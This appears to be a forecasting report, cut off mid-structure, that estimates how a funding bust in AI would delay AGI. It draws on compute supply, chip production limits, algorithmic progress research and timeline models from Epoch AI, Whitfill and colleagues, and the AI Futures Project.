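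Cheap chips would not necessarily go to researchers with little money. The best recent evidence comes from the boom. In 2026 xAI rented all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Smaller customers meanwhile struggled to rent anything. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything.

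If expensive credit bankrupted some neoclouds while demand for AI held up, the richest developers would probably take over their chips in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there would be plenty left to take over. Chip rents would fall far enough to help universities and small companies only if demand for AI fell. Even then, capacity might return to the market slowly. According to Patel, more than 98 percent of CoreWeave's computing power is on contracts of over three years, so customers would have to default for much of it to become available early. Old chips scattered across many sites would also be better suited to experiments than to training the largest models, which requires many chips working closely together.

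### Lead times

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of a developer's computing power adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and putting it to use. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one that costs $10 billion to $30 billion and needs its own power plant takes two to three. A $300 billion project would require the chip industry to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

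Longer lead times slow growth because investors do not know what returns to expect. They prefer to pay for one step and see how much the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so a longer step delays that decision. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moves the date to around 2035.

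The five-year delay is a large effect, but it depends on an uncertain number. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI gives the increase per tenfold step as eight months and accepts that it might be only four. Some companies also build much faster than the estimates allow. xAI, for example, finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Investors have also not yet become as patient as the argument predicts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

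Lead times also explain why a cut in spending might take a couple of years to take effect, as Todd argued. According to Patel, part of Google's spending in 2026 went on deposits for turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029. Recovery would be slow for the same reason. A company that started building again in 2030 would wait until about 2032 for its first gigawatt site.

### Limits on chip production

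Chip production limits how much computing power money can buy. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. Patel calculated how many of these machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The main processors need about 55,000 silicon wafers, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so supplying one gigawatt of chips in a year takes about three and a half machines.

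Patel expected the world to have about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so this limit is still some way off. But AI companies have grown partly by taking chipmaking capacity from makers of phones and computers, and they can take that capacity only once. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take almost 60 percent of the newest large-scale production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2026, and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC could not expand quickly because it had run out of clean-room space. In remarks quoted by Stratechery, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him that TSMC's silicon was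 the bottleneck.

ASML has since announced faster growth. It can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Both increases together would bring output to about 110 machines a year, a level Patel had not expected until around 2030. Because the machines last for many years, the total number in use would still grow by only about 25 percent a year.

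These limits are partly a product of the investment cycle. Chip factories are cheap compared with the demand they serve. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending. But Patel says the industry's suppliers are reluctant to expand because they have lived through earlier booms and busts. Fear of a bust can therefore limit the growth of computing power even if no bust comes.

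In August 2026, Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* based a new argument for a slowdown mainly on physical limits. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Nesov expects annual production of new computing power to grow more slowly from about 2028, because there will be too few EUV machines and skilled workers. Total computing power will keep rising for a while as new chips add to the old. Then, around 2032, retirements of old chips will begin to catch up with new production, and growth in the total will slow much more sharply.

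An example shows why the second slowdown comes a few years after the first. Suppose chips last five years, and annual production grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and 1.2-fold a year from then on. The stock of chips is then the last five years of production. It grows about 1.7-fold in 2029, because output in 2028 was much larger than in earlier years, but only 1.3-fold in 2032 and 1.2-fold in 2033.

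One reader replied that TSMC would not repeat its mistake over clean rooms, that new chips would be faster, and that Google and Chinese companies could make up for any failure by Nvidia. Nesov answered that transistors have almost stopped shrinking, while newer production methods need more EUV passes per wafer. If so, annual output of computing power would grow little faster than the number of EUV machines. ASML's plans show that suppliers respond to demand, as the reader expected. But growth of a quarter a year in the number of machines is far below 2.5-fold, and better chip design would have to make up the difference. The argument for a slowdown around the end of the decade is strong, though the exact date depends on how long owners keep old chips. Nesov gives even odds that AI takes off before 2032, in which case the limit would come too late to matter.

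### Slower growth without a bust

Growth in computing power has slowed since the start of the boom. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock was tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with a 20 percent share and kept up that pace, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as everyone else. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

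This expected slowdown makes a bust matter less, because there is less growth to lose. If spending would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a two-year halt in its growth leaves developers with about a sixth of the computing power they would have had. But if limits on chip production would have held growth in computing power to 1.56-fold a year anyway, and better chips alone still increase it 1.4-fold a year during the halt, developers end up with about 80 percent of what they would have had.

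Shortages also protect computing power from small spending cuts. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that hyperscalers would have spent more if they could have got the chips. While chips remain scarce, a modest fall in demand shortens the wait for them and lowers prices, but the factories still sell everything they make. Only a cut deep enough to leave factories idle would reduce the number of new chips.

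A cut that deep would probably also lead TSMC and ASML to postpone their own expansion. A new chip factory takes four to five years to plan and build, so some of the lost computing power would still be missing in the early 2030s, even if investors had long since regained their enthusiasm.

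## Whether research progress needs the money

A chip shortage in the early 2030s would delay AGI only if building it still required more chips by then, and it might require a new idea instead.

### The case that AGI is waiting for an idea

On this view, today's language models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after training, and no amount of computing power will supply it. Somebody has to work out how to add it. A small group could do that on a modest budget, next year or in 2045, so the date would have little to do with share prices.

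Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows for such an invention at any time. In the comments, Nesov added that existing computing power seems sufficient to exploit it. The chips bought during the boom would still be running in a bust. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a successor to language models that needs very little compute to get from a blank starting state to AGI. If Byrnes is right, even a bust that bankrupted every neocloud would leave more than enough chips.

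We can't test predictions about an idea nobody has had yet, but past ideas offer some guidance. Nesov remarked that it took, in some sense, more than 60 years to invent the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A reader objected that even a minimal Transformer has tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), so for most of those years no computer could have made it useful. An idea can be easy to write down but useless until computers are powerful enough to run it. Nesov and Byrnes are betting that today's computers are already powerful enough for the missing idea.

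### Where better methods have come from

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

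In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, counting better data and all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and Ho accepts a critic's point that this could have made its growth rate up to nine times too high.

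In an investment bust, the source of efficiency gains matters more than their exact size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without certain improvements to see how much compute each one saved. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over LSTMs, the standard design before the Transformer, but the combined changes delivered only a 7.9-fold improvement.

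The team then compared LSTMs with Transformers at several sizes and found that the gap grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. In 2022, developers corrected how they divide compute between bigger models and more data, which also helped large models most. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

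A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards would still have seemed to improve its methods every year, because its lead over an imaginary company using LSTMs would have grown with its budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent Transformers appear to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

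Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's projections to estimate how methods would have improved if compute had stopped growing. As compute grew, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If every training run had been limited to 10^18 operations, which one H100 at full speed can do in about 17 minutes, they would have become 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven.

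### The claim that compute explains over 90 percent

One reader of Nesov's post cited Forethought's analysis for a stronger claim, that more than 90 percent of algorithmic progress is "basically downstream of scaling compute". If that is right, the case that timelines don't depend on investment is much weaker, because a budget freeze would also stop most of the algorithmic progress that was supposed to make up for it.

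Forethought's own numbers do not support 90 percent on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use. On that scale, a 155-fold gain is about half of a 21,400-fold gain, so fixed compute would have halved progress. The 88 percent from Gundlach and colleagues is a different measure. It is the share of progress that came from two methods whose benefits grow with scale, including the benefits those methods would have brought even on small computers.

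The claim may still be truer of the future than of the past. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which can't be repeated. Byrnes guesses that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 together gave less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year.

The experiments behind all this were tiny. The LSTM runs each used less than 10^17 operations, which an H100 chip can do in 100 seconds, while the 2023 estimates concern models trained with over 100,000 times as many. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and underlies the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from techniques like this, which are applied after a model's initial training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works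 poorly on small models, but nobody has measured this cleanly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many models on one scale of capability, had too few models of different sizes to test this.

Recent history also gives some reason to doubt the claim. Ho points out that AI improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But this doesn't show that progress was cheap, because OpenAI was spending more on computing outside the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the company's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

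*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they had ever larger computers to use. If budgets were frozen, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do. This is plausible, but frontier companies have never had to try it, and their staff would need time to change direction.

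### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested this by training small models on every combination of published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest methods and data together improved on the oldest by about 57 percent a year.

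Nanochat, a project by OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, gives a somewhat faster rate. It matched the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold gain over seven years from methods, data and better use of the chips, or a little over 90 percent a year. This is real progress on a hobbyist's budget, although nanochat's methods and data came from people with much more money.

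So if compute stopped growing, methods and data might keep improving at roughly half their usual rate, but even that would cost money. Developers have already done much of the cheap work of filtering the web, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A company short of cash could cut those purchases within months.

On the other hand, some research would become unnecessary if the amount of compute stopped growing. Dwarkesh Patel and Han argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Without further growth, the people who solve those problems could work on something else.

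### What experiments cost

The best evidence that developing new ideas takes money is how AI companies use their computers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of documents the company had shown investors. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

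Those final runs came to only 9.6 percent of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, using documents from their stock-market listings. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3 percent of the $216 million spent by Z.ai. The rest went on test runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models, so "experiments" is a slightly loose term for all of it.

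If OpenAI had lost half of its $5 billion but kept the full $500 million for final runs, spending on everything else would have fallen 56 percent, from $4.5 billion to $2 billion. The effects of that cut would have shown up only in later models.

It is hard to say how much a funding cut would damage research progress. A sensible company would drop its least promising experiments first, and extra researchers might make up for some of the missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other was inconclusive.

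Results from small experiments don't always hold at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted by Ho. Conversely, a method that gets better with scale may look useless in a small test, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so a company short of compute may discard the idea it needs. The small group with a breakthrough could therefore have the right idea and be unable to tell, unless the idea works on small computers, as Byrnes expects.

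Companies that trail the frontier can save money by copying the leaders. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. Trailing companies would have less to copy if the leaders cut spending, so their low costs are poor evidence that the frontier could advance as cheaply.

### Researchers

Frontier AI companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. By another estimate, their staff has grown about 140 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT. These figures include all employees, among them the many salespeople the companies have hired. According to a 2024 estimate, salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model.

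With growth that fast, layoffs do less harm than they seem to. If a company's staff grows by 140 percent a year, dismissing a fifth of them returns it to its headcount of three months earlier. An end to growth does more harm. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, because the easy discoveries come first. If AI is similar, a research staff of constant size would make slower progress each year, though its members would also gain experience.

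Researchers' pay would fall quickly in a crash because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Some would leave for finance or other well-paid work. Many would probably stay in AI research, since rival AI companies would be paying less too, and universities could afford to hire people they now lose to industry.

A bust's effect on students takes longer to reach research. The number of new computer science majors at North American research universities fell by about half in the years after the dot-com crash. A student put off by a bust in 2027 would not have become an experienced researcher until the mid-2030s, so the loss is important to someone who expects AGI in 2045 but irrelevant to someone who expects it by 2030.

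### AI systems that do research

AI companies are already replacing some of this labour with AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact share.

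A software feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself would make a funding shock matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the field was to such a loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is 9 percent a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. By this rough measure, the loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger, though most of the evidence predates August.

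AI systems that do research also need computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, but further growth will take chips away from experiments or paying customers. AI that proposes more ideas also creates more experiments to run.

A company also can't expect steady results from buying more AI labour. In an experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, but they kept finding improvements. The comparison rests on a single agent run and one kind of task. AI may do better at improving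 data, where it can test many datasets by trial and error.

Automating research makes it less sensitive to a short cash shortage but more sensitive to a long halt in the supply of chips. A company has to pay salaries every month, while a chip it already owns costs little more than the electricity to run it. In a bust, a company could lose a third of its staff and keep its AI systems doing research around the clock, provided it didn't have to rent those chips to customers to survive.

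### Whether the boom crowds out basic research

Some well-known researchers think the money has done harm. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025) that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions". In Amii's *Rich Sutton’s New Path for AI* (2024), he said that researchers work on what they can do "instead of noticing what they can't do".

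François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI's success led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that language models "have sucked the oxygen out of the room", drawing in money and people that might have gone to other approaches.

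Critics of the boom also cite Karpathy, who rejoined OpenAI in early 2023, reportedly hoping to do fundamental research. He left about a year later, after the company wanted him to work on products. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account of one person's job.

If Sutton and Chollet are right, a bust might bring a new approach sooner. Talented people would have less reason to work on language models, second-hand chips would be cheap, and investors would be looking for something different. But investors who had lost a lot of money on AI might avoid the whole field, and companies short of cash tend to cut their most speculative research first.

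The boom has also funded researchers who disagree with the industry's main approach. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that 2026 begins a new age of research and that making models 100 times larger would help but would not transform AI. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Rich Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Both men are famous, however, and a young researcher with the same ideas might not be able to raise any money.

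Better evidence would come from counting the people and money outside language models. Their share has surely fallen, but that alone is weak evidence of crowding out. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 and the share working on other approaches drops from 50 percent to 5 percent, 50 researchers still work on them. Crowding out means that their number fell, or that good proposals that would once have been funded no longer are. Even then, a bust would help only if the people who lost their jobs took up those neglected approaches. During the AI winters, some researchers left AI instead.

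Chollet also called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now that a language model leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. Even if Chollet is right that AGI needs a different approach, language models may help find it, and a bust would leave them less computing power to do so.

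## How long a funding shock would delay AGI

Two groups have modeled how long a loss of computing power would delay AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast the time horizon of AI agents. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models how AI gradually takes over AI research. Both forecast milestones narrower than AGI, such as month-long software tasks or the full automation of coding. Their estimated delays range from about one year to nine, largely because the groups studied different shocks at different dates.

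### Why time horizons might track compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best AI agents grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did the total computing power that OpenAI used for experiments and training. Two equations connect the trends. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F can be any smooth function. The second is a standard equation from the economics of research:

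growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

Each improvement makes the next one harder, so progress would gradually fade if experiment compute stayed constant. Steady progress requires steadily growing experiment compute. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, so ten times as much experiment compute would eventually make methods about nine times as efficient.

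If a company always splits its compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, the two equations reduce to one:

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This requires the time horizon to follow a power law in effective compute, so that every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 2.8.

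*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that compute would grow about 3.7 times more slowly if spending leveled off in a bust and only better chips added computing power. A time horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 26 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check the power law, the team compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect training compute. The team inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. It measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

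The result was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text regardless of their size, so the ratio of model size to data differed between models. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

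The gains still tapered off slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this in their forecast, the delays got longer. A compute slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two, because each further step needed more compute than the last.

The test shows that more training compute gives longer time horizons when methods stay the same, but it can't show the other half of the argument, that methods improve because of experiment compute. With a ratio of 0.95, training compute and better methods each account for about half of the growth in time horizons. If methods improved at the same pace regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about a quarter instead of a half.

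The historical trends can't settle this either. OpenAI's staff and spending also grew roughly exponentially, so each would fit the time horizon data about as well as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model and found that halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent. A bust would probably reduce hiring too, which would bring the slowdown back towards 50 percent.

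### The forecast and the faster trend

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, computing power keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because AI reaches a given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower growth.

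This projection is based on OpenAI's plans, which assumed that the company would keep growing. A bust would slow compute growth earlier and by more.

But AI agents have since improved faster than the old trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks on which the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole period since 2019. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 3.8 doublings. At the recent pace, that would happen around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. The four-year delay would disappear for this milestone, but later ones would still be delayed.

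The starting point is uncertain, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The faster trend may not last. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that it came from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning since 2024, in which case the pace should fall back towards its long-run average. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of training, but once it makes up most of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, much of the recent pace came from a one-time shift in how developers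 used their compute, and time horizons would become more sensitive to funding again.

### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the AI Futures Project, gives researchers and AI agents a larger role. It treats research effort as a combination of experiment compute, coding labour and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort improves the methods, which raises effective compute, which in turn produces AI that can do more of the coding and research. The main milestone before AGI is the automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

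With Kokotajlo's preferred settings, the automated coder arrived in 2030 in the model and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When the project reran the model with no growth in training or experiment compute after the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039, a delay of about nine years. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, a delay of about one year.

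The difference arises because the company stops adding compute but keeps what it has, so at first researchers can run as many experiments as before. After a year, they have between a third and a half of the compute they would otherwise have had, and after four years, less than a tenth.

The project's estimates give a rough idea of how much this slows research. Ten times the experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort. At the growth rates in the model, compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort and staff for most of the rest. Software progress would therefore fall to about 30 percent of its normal rate, but only after many years. It would average about half its normal rate over the first 12 years.

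Training compute normally provides roughly the other half of progress, and the stop removes that half immediately. With that half gone and the rest running at half speed, progress falls to a quarter of its normal rate. Three years of progress then take 12, so a stop in 2027 pushes the automated coder from 2030 to 2039.

A company that stops growing in 2029 has only 1.2 years of progress left to make and has accumulated chips for another two years. It reaches the milestone before its software research slows much, so it loses mainly the growth in training compute. The remaining progress takes 2.2 years instead of 1.2.

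The step from the automated coder to superintelligence also took longer with the earlier stop, at more than five years with the 2027 stop and about four with the 2029 stop. A bust that comes too late to delay the automation of coding by much could still delay superintelligence considerably.

One reader applied the project's framework to a military attack and found a similar pattern. In that analysis, destroying 90 percent of the leading developer's compute and damaging the chip supply chain would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but by only six months if the attack came shortly before the developer finished training a superintelligence.

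Most busts would be milder than a complete stop. A company with a flat budget would keep buying better chips every year, and its budget would probably eventually grow again.

### Losing nine tenths of the compute

In 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that an AI company that lost 90 percent of its computing power would progress about six times more slowly than one whose computing power had stopped growing, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown would be even larger relative to a company whose computing power was still growing.

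The estimate uses a revised version of the model. The older version multiplied all the training compute a company had ever used by the efficiency of its latest methods, as if a new method could improve training runs that had finished years before. The revised version counts compute at the efficiency of the methods in use at the time:

rate of progress = T × S / K

T is the computing power now going into training, S is the efficiency of current methods, and K is the effective compute the company has accumulated so far. If T falls tenfold, progress immediately slows tenfold, then partly recovers as methods improve.

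The size of the recovery depends on r, the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and b, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find and plays the same part as β in the equation Whitfill and colleagues use. Consider two companies at the same level of capability, one with all its compute and one with a tenth of it. If the smaller company progresses N times more slowly, its T × S must be N times smaller. Since its T is ten times smaller, its S must be 10/N times larger, which means it reached this level later and with better methods.

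Those better methods are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^b, and the company has r times less research effort to improve them with. In the long run, with computing power constant, capability and methods improve at the same rate. Therefore:

N = r × (10/N)^b

N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

For example, if r is 2.5 and b is 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. The smaller company's methods are twice as efficient, which makes the next improvement twice as hard, and it has 2.5 times less research effort, so it progresses five times more slowly. With the same b, a sixfold slowdown requires an r of 3.6. N would be close to r if ideas hardly got harder to find, and would approach the full factor of ten if they got harder very quickly.

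Timing affects this result much less than it affected the results for the compute stops. For a cut two years before the automated coder, the median slowdown was about fivefold instead of sixfold. But the slowdown is a ratio of speeds, so the same slowdown causes a longer delay when more progress remains.

Few busts would take away nine tenths of the industry's chips. Even if nobody bought new ones for three years, the industry would lose only about 15 percent of its stock. If smaller cuts follow the same curve as the project's median, a 15 percent loss would slow progress by about 13 percent compared with a constant stock, and a loss of half would slow it 1.7-fold. The tenfold cut is a better guide to what could happen to a single developer that could no longer afford the chips it rents. If a rival took over those chips, the developer would lose far more than the field as a whole.

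### A three-year freeze in spending

The models' results are much closer when the shock is the same. Suppose AI spending would have grown 2.5-fold a year, but instead stays level for three years and then resumes that growth from the same level. Chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year during the freeze. Without the freeze, the milestone would have been three years away when it began. The table shows how long the freeze delays the milestone, ignoring for now the chips already on order.

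| How research responds | Three-year freeze | Permanent freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Methods keep improving threefold a year | 14 months | 2 years |
| Research slows gradually (AI Futures Model, simplified) | 22 months | 4 years |
| Research slows in proportion to compute (Whitfill and colleagues) | 26 months | 8 years |

In the last row, progress is 3.7 times slower, so a three-year freeze yields about ten months of progress, a loss of 26 months. If the freeze is permanent, the remaining progress takes about 11 years instead of three.

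In the first row, the freeze cuts growth in effective compute by a factor of 2.5 in each of the three years, which leaves effective compute about 16 times lower than it would otherwise have been. Effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, so making up the loss takes 14 months.

The middle row uses a simpler calculation than the full model, so its figures are rougher. It gives training compute and methods equal weight, assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, and adds 15 percent a year to research effort to account for a growing staff. With the project's own, slower forecast of compute growth, this calculation gives a wait of 12 to 13 years for the 2027 compute stop, close to the full model's 12.

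The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest for a temporary freeze, but about four times the lowest for a permanent one. How much research depends on compute therefore matters little for predicting the effect of a short bust, but it matters more for a long one because the effect of missing experiments builds up. The middle row fits the historical evidence best, since Forethought's figures imply that fixed compute would have roughly halved past algorithmic progress.

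All these delays are based on the assumption that computing power would otherwise have kept growing 3.5-fold a year. If limits on chip production had held its growth to 1.56-fold a year anyway, the delay from the three-year freeze in the last row would be nine months instead of 26. A bust after 2028 might therefore delay AGI by less than the table suggests, unless it also stopped chipmakers from expanding.

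### When slower spending reaches research

Computing power would keep growing for a while after spending froze. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that both would freeze at once, though they acknowledge that companies need time to turn compute into better methods and finished models. Given the lead times for large data centres estimated in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the months of training that follow, a company that stopped approving such projects today might not release a weaker model than planned for two or three years.

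This lag can greatly shorten the forecast delay. Suppose a company froze its plans at the start of 2027 but kept receiving chips it had already ordered until the start of 2029. In the AI Futures Model, that is equivalent to the later compute stop, which delays the automated coder by one year instead of nine. In the permanent spending freeze example, a two-year lag reduces the delay from about eight years to under three if research slows in proportion to compute. With the simplified AI Futures Model, the delay falls from four years to about one.

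The lag between a funding shock and the resulting shortage of compute does not reduce the delay to distant milestones. The shortage starts later but also ends later, because new data centres take just as long to build after investors return. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can therefore ignore a two-year lag, but someone who expects it in 2028 might conclude that a bust in 2027 would come too late to delay it.

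Some cuts take effect much sooner. A company can dismiss researchers or stop renting chips as soon as its contracts allow. It can also switch its own chips from running experiments to serving paying customers within days. The lag of two or three years applies to large new data centres, and it protects research only if the company keeps using its existing chips for research.

### How much progress remains

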